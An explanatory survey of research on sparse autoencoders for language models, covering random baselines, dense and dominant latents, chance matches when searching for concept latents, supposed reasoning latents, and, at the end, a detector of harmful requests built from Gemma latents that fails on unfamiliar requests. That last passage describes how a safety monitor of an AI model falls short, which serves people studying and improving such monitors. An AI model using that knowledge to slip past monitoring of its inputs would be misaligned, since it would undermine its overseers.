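x = Dz + noise

Multiplying by any weight matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z + W × noise

Multiplying by the matrix W, whether or not it is trained, changes the directions from D to WD but leaves the strengths z the same. Whatever was rare and separate before the multiplication is still rare, so an autoencoder can learn latents that fire in much the same places.

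Real layers also contain non-linear steps, so Heap's team tested small random networks on artificial data. Each input had 256 entries and combined about five of 512 known directions. As expected, autoencoders could represent these inputs more sparsely than random noise with the same average and spread. The gap was much smaller after both had passed through a random network, because the noise had become easier to represent sparsely. Random networks may therefore create some sparsity as well as preserve it. The team did not determine which effect matters more in random transformers.

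Heap's results weaken the inference that a latent with readable examples represents something the model learned, which is the only support most labels have. They don't undermine the evidence from a latent's effects on the output. When Bricken's team removed the Arabic-script latent, the trained model got worse at predicting Arabic. A random network's predictions are useless with or without its "papers" latent, so removing that latent can't cause a similar loss.

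### Autoencoders with frozen parts

Korznikov and colleagues randomised the autoencoder and left the language model alone. Besides ordinary autoencoders, they trained three restricted versions:

- Frozen decoder: the decoder directions are random and never change. Training can still adjust the encoder, which controls when each latent fires.
- Soft-frozen decoder: the decoder directions start out random and can turn, but their cosine similarity to the starting direction must stay at or above 0.8. The encoder is free to learn.
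- Frozen encoder: the encoder weights are random and never change. Training adjusts only the decoder and the threshold above which each latent fires.

The researchers reasoned that if ordinary autoencoders learn meaningful latents, they should clearly outperform all three. Most of the tests used autoencoders with 73,728 latents, trained on 500 million tokens of text at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B.

To measure interpretability, the team randomly sampled 200 latents from each version, excluding dead ones. GPT-4o-mini described each latent from up to 15 of its top examples. It then took a detection test with 50 passages that activated the latent and 50 random passages.

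For the BatchTopK design, the fully trained version scored 0.90 on average and the soft-frozen version 0.88. The frozen encoder did much worse. About 30 per cent of its latents scored above 0.7, which is still surprisingly many given that its weights are random. The team's examples of readable latents from the restricted versions include expressions about future events and deadlines, words for kindness, and names of sports teams. These examples came from the top scorers, so they show that such latents exist but don't show that they are typical.

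The researchers compared the versions on other standard tests. In sparse probing, they pick the latent that best separates texts with a concept from texts without it, such as positive reviews from negative ones, and measure how accurately it classifies new texts. Guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5. A variant uses the best five latents. In causal editing, they replace some of the latent strengths for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The aim is to make the model place Paris in Japan but still say that its people speak French. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

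| BatchTopK, layer 12, L0 of 160 | Explained variation | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The paper's abstract reports that the baselines match full training on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and editing (0.73 against 0.72). But the probing figure comes from the frozen decoder and the editing figure from the soft-frozen one. No single restricted version came that close on all three measures. The soft-frozen decoder scored well below full training on probing with five latents, as did the frozen decoder on editing.

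"Match" also overstates the results as a whole. The team made 30 comparisons on each measure, across two models, three layers and two designs. Full training was significantly better in all 30 for reconstruction, 21 for probing with one latent and 20 for editing. Each version had only three training runs, so a real gap could fail to reach significance.

The editing results for the other two layers provide little evidence either way about what the autoencoders learned, because even the fully trained ones barely beat an edit that changes nothing. Such an edit scores 0 on the intended fact and 1 on the others, for an average of 0.5. At layer 19 of Gemma and layer 16 of Llama 3 8B, every version scored between 0.48 and 0.54.

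Learned latents had a clearer advantage in older comparisons. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* reported in 2023 that learned latents were more interpretable than directions found by other methods. A preliminary post, *autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives*, found much the same against several baselines. The frozen encoder's poor scores are consistent with both, but the newer result is that a partly random dictionary can come close to a fully trained one.

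### How a random direction can pick out a concept

A latent with random encoder weights can respond to sports teams partly because latents fire rarely. With 160 of 73,728 latents active on each token, the average latent fires on about one token in 460.

Suppose, for simplicity, that a model's activation vectors fall into 1,000 tight clusters of equal size, each containing similar pieces of text. A latent that fires on one token in 460 then covers only about two clusters. Its encoder weights can point in any direction. Some clusters will lie further along that direction than others, and a high enough threshold excludes all but the furthest two.

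The latent looks as though it stands for sport if those two clusters are football reports and cricket reports, but it looks polysemantic if they are football reports and tax law. Related texts tend to lie near one another, so a latent combines related clusters more often than it would if the clusters were scattered at random. Bolukbasi's team had described the same effect in BERT.

Real clusters are looser and vary in size, so a random direction will usually pick up parts of several clusters. This fits the frozen encoder's results, in which most latents scored poorly and a minority scored well. Having many latents also raises probing scores. Korznikov and colleagues point out that among tens of thousands of latents, some will line up with almost any concept by chance, and the test picks the best one.

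In Heap's random networks, texts probably cluster mainly because they contain the same word. Gemma is a trained model, so if its activity places different expressions of kindness near one another, it has learned to do that. A random direction that picks out these expressions would be a poor guide to how Gemma uses the concept, but its readable examples would still reflect something Gemma had learned.

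Heap's team tested whether readable latents require a trained language model, and found that latents for single words don't. Korznikov's team tested whether readable latents require a fully trained dictionary. A latent could fail this second test and still respond to a real pattern in the model's activity, but we couldn't assume that its decoder direction is one the model itself uses.

### How much the frozen versions could learn

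The soft-frozen decoder produced the most striking interpretability score, but it is also the least random of the three versions. A similarity of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by about 37 degrees. If r is the starting direction, the latent can end up at

d = 0.8r + 0.6u

where u is any direction at right angles to r, and training can choose it. Gemma's activation vectors have 2,304 entries. In a space that large, a random direction typically has a similarity of only about 1/√2,304, or 0.02, to any particular concept's direction. A soft-frozen latent can raise this to about 0.6, nearly thirty times as much.

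Korznikov's team argue that these latents can't have found the model's true directions. They calculate a chance of less than one in 10³¹⁵ that a given direction is close enough for a latent to reach from any of the 73,728 starting points. That rules out a close match, but a latent with a similarity of 0.6 to a concept can still contribute much of that concept to the reconstruction.

The team also tried stricter limits. With a minimum similarity of 0.95, which allows a turn of about 18 degrees, the probing score fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68. These results answer the objection fairly well, though even these latents can reach a similarity of 0.31 to a chosen direction. The comparison didn't include the interpretability score.

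A more basic difficulty is that interpretability tests measure when a latent fires, which the encoder controls. Both decoder restrictions leave the encoder free to train, so a soft-frozen latent can learn to fire on kind words as precisely as an ordinary one, yet add a partly wrong vector to the reconstruction. Its score of 0.88 shows that a good label is little evidence about the decoder direction, but not that the firing pattern arose by chance. Freezing the encoder tests whether it did, and in that test full training made a large difference.

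Even the frozen decoder depended partly on the data, because the researchers drew its random directions to match the overall spread of Gemma's activity. They chose this over drawing them uniformly after trying both, because it raised the explained variation from 0.43 to 0.57. With the JumpReLU design, the frozen decoder reached 0.58, still far below the 0.85 reached with full training.

The team designed the soft-frozen version to test their suspicion that ordinary autoencoders may get most of their performance from small adjustments to random starting directions, which they call lazy training. In one JumpReLU autoencoder, most decoder directions had barely moved after 5 per cent of training, yet the explained variation was already 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end.

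Results from repeated training suggest that many latents move much further. Suppose a latent starts in unrelated directions in two runs and, in both, turns towards the same target as far as the 0.8 limit allows. The two final directions would have a similarity of only about 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. But 42 per cent of the latents in Paulo and Belrose's two runs had a partner with a similarity of at least 0.7, so at least one latent in each of those pairs must have turned well past the limit. Lazy training better explains the latents that appear in only one run, though this evidence comes from a different model and design.

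### Recovering directions that are known in advance

No one knows the true directions in Gemma, so Korznikov and colleagues also ran their test on artificial vectors with 3,200 known directions. They counted a direction as recovered if some latent had a similarity above 0.8 to it. Every design except TopK recovered fewer than a tenth of the directions, despite explaining most of the variation. BatchTopK recovered 297 and JumpReLU recovered 225.

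The most common directions appeared in about one vector in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. Almost all the recovered directions were common. An autoencoder can explain most of the variation by recovering the common directions, because rare ones contribute little to the total. If language models are similar, labels for common properties deserve more trust than labels for rare ones.

One weakness of the test is that the directions appeared independently, unlike concepts in real text. The team therefore repeated it on SynthSAEBench, an artificial dataset with more realistic relationships between directions. With 100 latents active at a time, the average similarity between a true direction and its closest latent was 0.83 for TopK and at most 0.50 for the other three designs. All four explained at least 84 per cent of the variation in the data.

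TopK's good results did not visibly carry over to Gemma, where its frozen versions also scored nearly as well as the fully trained ones. The researchers infer that its advantage was an artefact of the artificial setup, but that doesn't follow. If the usual tests can't distinguish good directions from random ones, as the rest of the paper argues, then we should expect similar scores even if TopK had found better directions in Gemma.

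Korznikov and colleagues have changed their paper's conclusions since February 2026. They ended the original abstract by concluding that autoencoders in their current state "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". In the ICML abstract, they conclude instead that current metrics are "insufficient to certify that SAEs have learned meaningful features". The evidence supports the second claim much better, and the team had always described the work as "not a verdict on SAEs as a paradigm".

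They recommend that anyone using such scores to promote a new design train the three restricted versions on the same data and report the gap on each measure separately. Each version took about 12 hours on one graphics processor in their experiments, so the comparison requires little enough compute to become routine.

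## The latents that are active most

Most interpretability scores are averages that count each latent equally, however often it fires. Even a random sample of latents can therefore make a dictionary look more interpretable than it is in use.

In a hypothetical dictionary of 100 latents, 95 are clear, and each fires on 1 per cent of tokens. No one can interpret the other five, and each fires on 19 per cent. An average token activates 95 × 0.01 = 0.95 clear latents and 5 × 0.19 = 0.95 unclear ones, so the five unclear latents produce half of all firings. In this example, the clear latents score 0.9 on an automated test and the unclear ones score 0.5, which is no better than guessing.

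| What the researcher samples | Share that is clear | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Latents | 95% | 0.88 |
| Firings | 50% | 0.70 |

A researcher who draws 20 latents at random has about a one-in-three chance of missing all five unclear ones. The average over latents is still the right measure for somebody who wants to pick a single good latent from the dictionary. But somebody who enters a sentence and reads the list of active latents will find half the list makes no sense.

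### Weighting scores by firing frequency

In *Negative results for SAEs on downstream tasks and deprioritising SAE research* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind recommended reporting an average interpretability score that weights each latent by how often it fires, alongside the usual average, which counts every latent equally. They had noticed that the latents active on an arbitrary sentence in Neuronpedia often lack a clear explanation.

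Their argument uses an extreme case. In a dictionary of 65,536 latents for Gemma 2 2B, for example, 2,304 meaningless latents, one for each entry of the activation vector, could rebuild the whole vector. The other 63,232 could each respond to one particular pair of words. More than 96 per cent of the latents would then be interpretable, but they would contribute almost nothing to the reconstruction. Checking L0 would reveal this at once, because over 2,300 latents would be active on every token, but milder versions are harder to spot.

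The usual training of JumpReLU autoencoders does little to prevent them. It penalises L0, which is the sum of all the latents' firing frequencies, so one latent that fires on 50 per cent of tokens costs the same as 50 latents that fire on 1 per cent each. Smith's team added a term that grows with the square of the frequency. Apart from constant factors, a latent with firing frequency f then costs

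f + f²/f₀

where f₀ sets the frequency at which the new term starts to dominate. With f₀ = 0.1, the latent that fires on half of all tokens costs 0.5 + 2.5 = 3, while the 50 rarer ones together cost 50 × 0.011 = 0.55.

The team trained dictionaries of about 131,000 latents on layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The new penalty removed nearly all the latents that fired on more than about 10 per cent of tokens, with slightly worse reconstruction. Interpretability scores averaged over latents showed no clear pattern across designs. When latents were weighted by how often they fired, the scores fell as L0 rose for nearly every design, though those of the JumpReLU variants rose again at high L0. The new penalty tended to beat standard JumpReLU on the weighted score, although Gated autoencoders did best at low L0. At every level of sparsity, latents that fired more often tended to have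 lower scores.

The weighting revealed something the plain average had hidden, but the team was unsure whether the new penalty was an improvement. The penalty might just split one uninterpretable latent into several rarer ones that are no easier to interpret. The frequent latents might also represent something real that nobody had yet learned to interpret.

### What frequent latents do

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) examined that possibility in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*. They call a latent dense if it fires on more than 10 per cent of tokens. They mostly studied Gemma Scope dictionaries of about 16,000 latents for Gemma 2 2B.

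Few latents are dense. Sun's team reports that 21 latents make up 20 per cent of the dense latents at layer 25, the model's last, which implies a total of about 105, or 0.6 per cent of the dictionary. About half of all random samples of 100 latents would contain no dense ones. Yet at least ten of the latents active on an average token must be dense.

To find out whether dense latents are an accident of training, the team removed from the model's activity every direction that an autoencoder's dense latents covered. A new autoencoder trained on what remained learned almost no dense latents. When the team instead removed the directions of an equal number of ordinary latents, the new autoencoder did learn dense ones. Longer training did not reduce their number. So the cause lies in the model's activity, though this doesn't show that each dense latent matches something the model uses as a unit.

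Many dense latents come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. A latent's strength can't go below zero, so an autoencoder needs two latents to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. Most latents that fire on more than 30 per cent of tokens have such a partner. Anyone who labels the two separately may not notice that they represent opposite ends of one scale.

The team sorted the dense latents into six classes using automatic tests.

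| Class | What the latents track | Test for membership |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text | Rank correlation with that distance stronger than 0.4 |
| Meaningful word | Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, as opposed to words like "the" | Word class predicts firing with an accuracy score above 0.75 (chance is 0.5) |
| Context-binding | Whichever idea is current in the text | Over 75% of the changes under steering go the expected way |
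| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token | At least 90 of the 100 tokens most promoted, or most suppressed, share a first character |
| Nullspace | Activity with little direct effect on the choice of next token | Over 20% of the encoder weight lies in that part of the space |
| Principal component | The direction along which the activity varies most | Similarity to that direction above 0.75 |

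The evidence that these latents serve a function in the model is strongest for some of the nullspace class. Their directions barely favour one next token over another, but removing one of them, latent 14325, had a large effect on the entropy of the model's output, which measures how widely probability is spread over possible next tokens. Freezing the step that rescales the activation vector before the output reduced this effect, which suggests that the model uses the direction to adjust its confidence through the rescaling. Other latents in the class had no noticeable effect on entropy.

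The context-binding latents fit the idea of a fixed label least well. Latents 7541 and 2009 at layer 12 form an opposite pair. In one text, the first seemed to follow facts about a casino and the second the search for a buyer. In another, they seemed to follow healthcare and a press conference, respectively. To test this, the researchers steered the model towards one latent or the other as it continued a text, then had a language model classify which latent's examples the continuation resembled.

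For the 11 best-performing pairs, the judge found 2 to 5 per cent of cases unclear when the examples came from the same text, and 53 to 80 per cent when they came from other texts. The directions could therefore represent whatever the current topic is. The team couldn't rule out that the directions stand for a general property too abstract to describe, and choosing the best pairs probably makes the effect look stronger than it usually is.

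The label for one of these latents can depend heavily on which examples are used. Given five examples of latent 7541 from a single text, Gemini 2.5 Flash described it as references to the *Beautiful Creatures* books. Given five from another text, it described the latent as references to the band Greta Van Fleet. When the examples came from five different texts, one of its descriptions was "Lists or enumerations of related items or concepts".

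### Hard to name or meaningless

A latent can have a clear function and still fail the usual tests of interpretability. An alphabet latent that promotes words beginning with R fires on 16 per cent of tokens. The texts on which it fires may have nothing visible in common, because they are alike in how the next word is likely to start. The tokens it promotes make its function obvious, since 98 of the top 100 begin with R. Like the reputation latent that Paulo's team found, it would probably score badly on a test that measures only how well a description predicts when the latent fires.

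This weakens the case for removing dense latents, but there is still reason to count them properly. If an unreadable latent is active on every third token and regulates the model's confidence, that function helps a reader only if someone has worked it out and written it on the label. Some of the six classes aren't concepts in the ordinary sense. One follows the direction of greatest variation, which is a mathematical description, and the team could not readily interpret its latents.

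Sun and colleagues explain fewer than half of the dense latents, even with these fairly lenient tests. They suspect that some of the rest are noisy mixtures of rarer properties. Others may cover the right part of the space along the wrong axes, since latents that are nearly always active together can represent that part equally well using many different sets of axes. The evidence therefore supports the claim that many dense latents are features, which is weaker than the claim in the paper's title.

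Whether a latent counts as dense also depends on the text. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) searches for latents specific to one language among those that fire on more than 10 per cent of the tokens in that language's texts. Such a latent can have a simple description and still fire rarely in a mixed collection of texts, as the Arabic-script latent did.

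### A ranking test for the most dominant latents

Frequency does not measure strength, so a latent that is weakly active on every token gets a large weight. In October 2026, Zhang and Wang proposed a measure that includes both. A latent's dominance on a token is its strength divided by the total strength of all latents active on that token. If the only active latents have strengths of 6, 3 and 1, their dominance is 60, 30 and 10 per cent. A latent's mean dominance is its average over all tokens, including those where it is inactive.

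The researchers computed this for more than 600 autoencoders, most of them for models with fewer than 3 billion parameters. In the median autoencoder, 3.3 per cent of the latents supplied half of the total activation, and the ten that fired most often supplied 7.8 per cent of the activation on an average token. In some autoencoders, those ten supplied over 30 per cent. The concentration was often greater in sparser autoencoders. The researchers find this surprising, but it is partly arithmetic, because each share is larger when fewer latents share the total.

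To compare dominant latents with others, Zhang and Wang ranked each autoencoder's latents by mean dominance and drew 20 from each quarter of the ranking. A small language model, Mistral 7B, described each latent from its 20 strongest passages. The prompt asked for at most 15 words, but the descriptions averaged about 23. The model then saw three new passages, one on which the latent fired strongly, one moderately, and one weakly or not at all. It used the description to rank them by how strongly the latent fired. The score is the share of 20 such rankings that were exactly right. Random guessing would score 17 per cent, and a judge that always recognised the weakest passage but guessed between the other two would score 50 per cent.

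The most dominant quarter of latents scored 61.8 per cent and the rest 64.1 per cent. The top quarter scored lower in 65 per cent of the autoencoders. If the autoencoders were independent, a difference this consistent would arise by chance less than once in ten million times. They are not fully independent, because hundreds of them share a few language models.

The difference is also small. Dominant latents average 12.4 correct answers out of 20, and other latents average 12.8. With hundreds of autoencoders, a statistical test can detect a gap that nobody inspecting a single latent would notice. Averaging does hide large differences between autoencoder designs, though.

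| Design | Most dominant quarter | Other three quarters | Gap in points | Median L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 61.5% | 67.4% | −5.9 | 49 |
| TopK | 59.2% | 64.3% | −5.1 | 100 |
| Matryoshka | 61.6% | 65.6% | −4.0 | 50 |
| P-annealing | 67.1% | 70.2% | −3.2 | 292 |
| ReLU | 60.5% | 61.6% | −1.1 | 354 |
| JumpReLU | 58.7% | 57.6% | +1.1 | 682 |
| Gated | 60.8% | 59.1% | +1.7 | 1,383 |

P-annealing changes the form of the sparsity penalty during training. JumpReLU and Gated showed no significant deficit, but these versions were hardly sparse. The median Gated autoencoder had more active latents per token than the activation vector had entries. On artificial data with better-matched sparsity, dominant latents did significantly worse in all 15 JumpReLU autoencoders but in only 3 of 15 Gated ones. The language model matters too. Across designs, dominant latents did 6.3 points worse for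 one family of autoencoders on Pythia 160M, but 2.7 points better for one family on GPT-2.

The gap remained when the researchers allowed longer descriptions and when they compared latents with similar firing frequencies. On six autoencoders, the gap was 11 points when Mistral both wrote and judged the descriptions, and 19 points when a much stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, did both. A weak judge may therefore hide part of the problem, but these six autoencoders already had an unusually large gap.

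The comparison leaves out most rare latents. A latent had to fire in at least 80 of the sampled sequences to be included, typically out of 1,600 sequences of 16 tokens each. In a dictionary of 65,536 latents with an L0 of 50, the average latent would fire about 20 times in such a sample and be excluded. The test therefore often compares very frequent latents with fairly frequent ones, and the 2.3 points are little evidence about the thousands of rare latents that make up most of a random sample.

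### What a low ranking score means

Zhang and Wang conclude that dominant latents are "systematically less monosemantic", but a latent could respond to only one concept and still do badly on the ranking test if the strength of its response varied for no describable reason. The researchers also gave a yes-or-no test to the same latents in two autoencoders with gaps of about 10 and 12 points on the ranking test, and found no gap. In those two cases, the descriptions predicted when dominant latents fire about as well as they did for other latents, but were worse at predicting how strongly dominant latents fire.

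Individual latents show the same pattern. One dominant latent with a description about commas in lists scored 100 per cent. Another, with a description about XML tags and their attributes, scored 0. XML is easy to name, so the description was probably wrong or didn't say which tags activate the latent most.

Experiments with known concepts support the researchers' reading better. The researchers built artificial data from 128 concepts and measured how much better each latent matched its closest concept than its second closest. This margin was significantly smaller for dominant latents in 71 of 105 autoencoders. Yet dominant latents also matched their closest concept better than other latents did, with a correlation of 0.45 compared with 0.27. Their correlation rose to 0.62 when the researchers compared them with a combination of two concepts that counts as present if either one is. The dominant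 latents were meaningful, but a label naming one concept would have covered only part of what they represented.

A latent that accounts for a large share of the activation does not necessarily have a large influence on the model, although the paper calls dominant latents the most computationally important. Sun's nullspace latents reconstruct a large part of the activation that has little direct effect on the next token. Templeton's team also found that a latent's activation in Claude 3 Sonnet was a poor guide to its effect on the answer.

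### Different triggers, similar directions

Dominant latents are also more likely to have decoder directions close to another latent's. Zhang and Wang counted two latents as redundant if their decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In the median autoencoder, a latent in the most dominant quarter had 1.64 times as many redundant partners as the average active latent.

Here too the ratio makes the problem sound larger than it usually is. Depending on the design, only 0.2 to 3.8 per cent of latents in the top quarter had any such partner. Redundancy was much more common among the ten most dominant latents, which are the ones a reader sees most often. Between 21 and 40 per cent of these had a partner in the same quarter.

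One pair comes from a TopK autoencoder with about 65,000 latents for Pythia 160M. Latent 41902 fires on "the", and latent 46571 fires on possessives such as "whose" and the ending "'s". In a sample of text, the first fired 316 times and the second 57 times, but they fired together only seven times. Anyone reading their example texts would give them different names, and both names would correctly describe when they fire.

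Their decoder directions, however, have a similarity of 0.74. The researchers added each direction to the model's activity in 18 prompts where neither latent was naturally active. Both raised the score of one chosen next word, "aim", by similar amounts (0.56 and 0.61 on average), and their effects on the output as a whole had a similarity of 0.94. Plausibly, both make the model more likely to predict a noun. If so, no single latent in the dictionary accounts for that effect, and switching off the "the" latent would leave it in place after every "whose".

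Zhang and Wang call this pattern sharding. Unlike absorption, it doesn't require one latent to be more general than the other. They call redundant directions "near-identical", which is a loose description at this threshold, since a similarity of 0.74 means an angle of about 42 degrees. Sharding accounts for only a minority of the redundant pairs. In 21.5 per cent of pairs, the two latents fired in largely separate places, and in another 15.3 per cent, one latent fired mostly where the other did.

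## Searching for a latent that fits a concept: reasoning, harmful requests and a misaligned persona

Researchers with a practical aim often start from a concept, such as reasoning or harmful intent, and look for latents that represent it. They collect texts with and without the concept and pick the latents that best separate the two. Chanin and colleagues found their first-letter latents by a similar search, but they could check every answer with a short program. Most concepts can't be checked this way, and a large dictionary nearly always contains a latent that seems to match.

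### How many matches chance supplies

Suppose a researcher has 100 texts, half of which contain the concept, and a dictionary of 100,000 latents unrelated to it. If each latent independently has an even chance of classifying each text correctly, the chance that a given latent classifies at least 70 correctly is about 0.000039, so about four of the 100,000 will do so. If the researcher also accepts latents that fire on the texts without the concept, the number doubles to about eight.

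With 1,000 texts, the four highest-scoring latents would reach only about 56 per cent by chance. Retesting the original four on new texts needs even less data, because the chance that any of them reaches 70 per cent again on 100 new texts is about one in 6,500.

Real latents aren't independent of each other, so the number of chance matches could be higher or lower than this estimate. A bigger problem is that texts with the concept usually also differ from the others in source, layout or other ways. A latent that responds to one of those differences will pass the test again on new texts from the same source.

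Dontsov, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck*, studied a reward model for mathematics, which scores each step of a solution so that another model can choose the best of several solutions. It helped ordinary mathematical models but not reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. To find out why, the researchers searched a dictionary of 32,768 latents for those more active on text from reasoning models. They used 72 pairs of text collections for the search, held back 36 for checking, and corrected for the number of latents they tested.

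Of the 50 latents that passed, ten responded to mathematical content or the structure of mathematical writing, and the other 40 to things like whitespace, punctuation and special characters. Labelling all 50 "reasoning" would have been wrong for most of them, even though the statistics were sound.

The held-back pairs were also not a fully independent check. All 108 pairs combine nine collections from reasoning models with 12 from other models, so the same models and problem sets appear in both the search and the check. The team infers that the reward model scores reasoning models by their style. This is plausible, but confirming it would require removing these latents and checking whether the scores change.

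### Latents for reasoning

Several of the same people had earlier looked for latents that represent reasoning itself. In *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) studied a version of Llama 8B trained to reason using the larger model DeepSeek-R1. They chose ten words that appeared much more often in DeepSeek-R1's solutions to a set of problems than in the reference solutions, and that seemed to express uncertainty, reflection or exploration. Words of this kind include "perhaps", "however" and "alternatively".

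They then scored all 65,536 latents in a dictionary by

score = N × H^0.7 − F

N is the latent's share of the dictionary's total activity near the ten words, from two tokens before to three after. F is its share everywhere else. H measures how evenly the latent responds to the ten words, from 0 if it responds to only one to 1 if it responds equally to all ten. For a latent that responds equally to only two, H is log 2 ÷ log 10, or 0.30, which multiplies N by 0.43. A latent with an H of 0 can't score above zero.

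The researchers took the 200 latents with the highest scores, read each one's examples and the tokens it promotes, and kept 46. They could not confidently classify the rest.

This search used only reasoning traces. The score compares some words in the traces with others, and the examples the researchers read also came from traces. The procedure can find latents that are active around "perhaps", but it can't show whether they also fire on "perhaps" in other kinds of text, such as a recipe.

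The steering results are the paper's main evidence that the latents do more than respond to particular words. The team tested all 46 latents on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, and chose the nine that helped most, plus latent 3942, which shortened the answers. They added each latent's direction at twice its maximum observed strength. The table shows three of the ten, with accuracy based on a majority vote over four answers.

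| Latent steered | AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond (science) | Thousands of tokens per answer, in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 93.2% | 50.0% | 12.4, 3.9, 7.9 |
| 61104 | 66.7% | 95.0% | 53.0% | 12.0, 3.6, 7.5 |
| 16778 | 56.7% | 94.0% | 51.0% | 14.1, 4.7, 9.0 |
| 3942 | 56.7% | 93.0% | 46.5% | 11.1, 3.4, 6.7 |

The paper's largest gain, 13.4 points, came from steering latent 61104 on AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems. The score rose from 16 correct answers to 20, while the other latents in the published table gained one or two. The best of ten results on such a small test is probably partly luck. The MATH-500 gains are also inflated, because the team chose the latents partly for their results on the same problems. The table compares steering only with no steering, so it doesn't show what steering with a random latent would do.

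The paper links better answers to longer reasoning, but its most successful latent, 61104, made the reasoning slightly shorter on all three tests. The latent that lengthened reasoning the most, 16778, raised the score by one problem on AIME and by about a point on each of the other two tests.

A comparison with the model before its reasoning training provides better support for the latents. The team trained a dictionary on ordinary Llama 3.1 8B, then continued training it on different combinations of model and text. They counted each of the 46 latents as present if a decoder direction in the new dictionary had a similarity of at least 0.7 to it.

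| Model | Text | Share of the 46 latents present |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 0% |
| Reasoning | Ordinary | 0% |
| Ordinary | Reasoning traces | 4% |
| Reasoning | Reasoning traces | 51–60% |

The latents' absence when the ordinary model reads the same traces suggests that they reflect something the reasoning model learned in its reasoning training. If they only detected words like "perhaps", we might expect most of them to appear in the ordinary model too. What the reasoning model learned could still be narrow, such as a new habit of using "wait" to start a fresh attempt, which would change its activity around that word.

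### Putting the favoured words into ordinary text

A direct test of a supposed reasoning latent is to put the words that activate it into text that contains no reasoning. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) did this for six open models in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* For each combination of model, layer and reasoning dataset, they picked the 100 latents whose peak activity differed most between reasoning text and ordinary web text. They then found the words and short phrases on which each latent fired most strongly, and inserted a few of them into 64-token passages of the ordinary text.

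The inserted words caused at least a small rise in activity in 45 to 90 per cent of the latents, depending on the combination, as measured by Cohen's d (the rise in a latent's average activity divided by its typical spread).

That headline range includes some weak effects. The threshold for a small rise was a d of 0.2. At that level, if activity follows a bell curve, a latent is more active on a passage with the words inserted than on one without them only 56 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no effect. The researchers also tried several ways of inserting the words and kept the strongest result for each latent. Across the 14 combinations in the paper's main results, an average of 44 per cent of latents passed the stricter threshold of 0.8, a strong effect that corresponds to about 71 per cent of comparisons, and another 26 per cent barely reacted.

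For latents that barely reacted, the team used Gemini 3 Pro to search for counterexamples in up to ten rounds. It guessed what a latent responded to and wrote text without reasoning that should activate it. It also paraphrased reasoning that had activated the latent, trying to keep the meaning but stop the latent from firing. The team examined 248 latents this way and judged none to be a genuine reasoning latent. Many responded to phrases that open an explanation, such as "Let's break down", or to formal framing like "The problem asks".

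The score of zero out of 248 is less decisive because the standard is very strict. Three counterexamples of each kind were enough to end the search. The Arabic-script latent missed some Arabic tokens and fired on some other text, and the "starts with S" latent did not fire on "short", so both might fail a similar test. Testing latents with well-established labels the same way would show whether the procedure rejects nearly everything.

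The results also don't directly refute Galichin's team. Ma and colleagues used the same dictionary for one of their models, where the inserted words affected 59 or 77 of the 100 latents, depending on the reasoning dataset. But they chose those latents by a different rule, so we can't tell from these results how many of the 46 would fail. Their steering test is also hard to compare with the Galichin team's work. It used three latents from an ordinary chat model, Gemma 3 12B, and two of them lowered accuracy on GPQA from 37.9 per cent to 13.6 and 20.2. The abstract calls these changes "minimal", but they are large. GPQA questions have four options, so scores below 25 per cent suggest that the steering disrupted the model's answers in general.

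The paper also gives a reason why sparse autoencoders might capture such words rather than reasoning itself. Suppose the activity during reasoning has two parts of equal total strength. One is a cue, such as "wait", which always has strength 1 along the same direction. The other varies from one piece of reasoning to the next and is spread over 100 directions, with a typical strength of 0.1 in each. With a sparsity penalty of 0.4, the best code subtracts 0.2 from every strength and sets any strength below 0.2 to zero. This leaves the cue with a strength of 0.8 but removes most of the varying part. By the paper's formula, at most about 5 per cent of the varying part's energy (its squared strength) survives.

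The calculation is correct, but it assumes that different pieces of reasoning share no direction except the cue's, which is the point in question. The researchers use the calculation only to motivate their experiments. They also note that reasoning could be spread over many latents, or mixed with cues inside single latents, and that their tests would not detect either case.

### One latent as a detector of harmful requests

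Reasoning is hard to define, which might explain why a latent fails to match it. Requests for harmful help are easier to label, and a reliable detector of them would be useful. Smith and colleagues tried to build one from the latents of Gemma 2 9B's chat version, in the same project that led them to recommend frequency-weighted scores.

The team had 4,046 labelled requests for training and 3,850 of different kinds for the main test, which included harmful requests that looked innocent and innocent ones that looked harmful. They expected latents to do well on this test because a detector built from a few meaningful units should be less able to pick up irrelevant quirks of the training texts than a linear probe, which can use every entry of the activation vector.

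The results were the opposite. The best single latent could not fit the training texts. A combination of about 20 latents could, and it also worked on new texts of the same kinds. It did clearly worse on the unfamiliar ones, while the linear probe was nearly perfect on both. Training the dictionary further on chat text closed only about half the gap.

One possible explanation is that Gemma doesn't represent harmful intent as a single unit, in which case the probe combines many concepts and the dictionary shouldn't have a latent for it. Another is that Gemma does represent the concept and the dictionary failed to learn it. The results don't show which explanation is correct, but they do show that the dictionary loses information. When the researchers trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original activity, it also did significantly worse on the unfamiliar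 requests.

The latents' one success was to reveal that harmful and harmless requests in the training data differed in formatting, for example in whether they ended with a bracket. The team noticed this by looking at which latents best separated the training texts, and removed the differences before the final comparison. This slightly disadvantaged the latents, because the linear probe might otherwise have learned to detect brackets.

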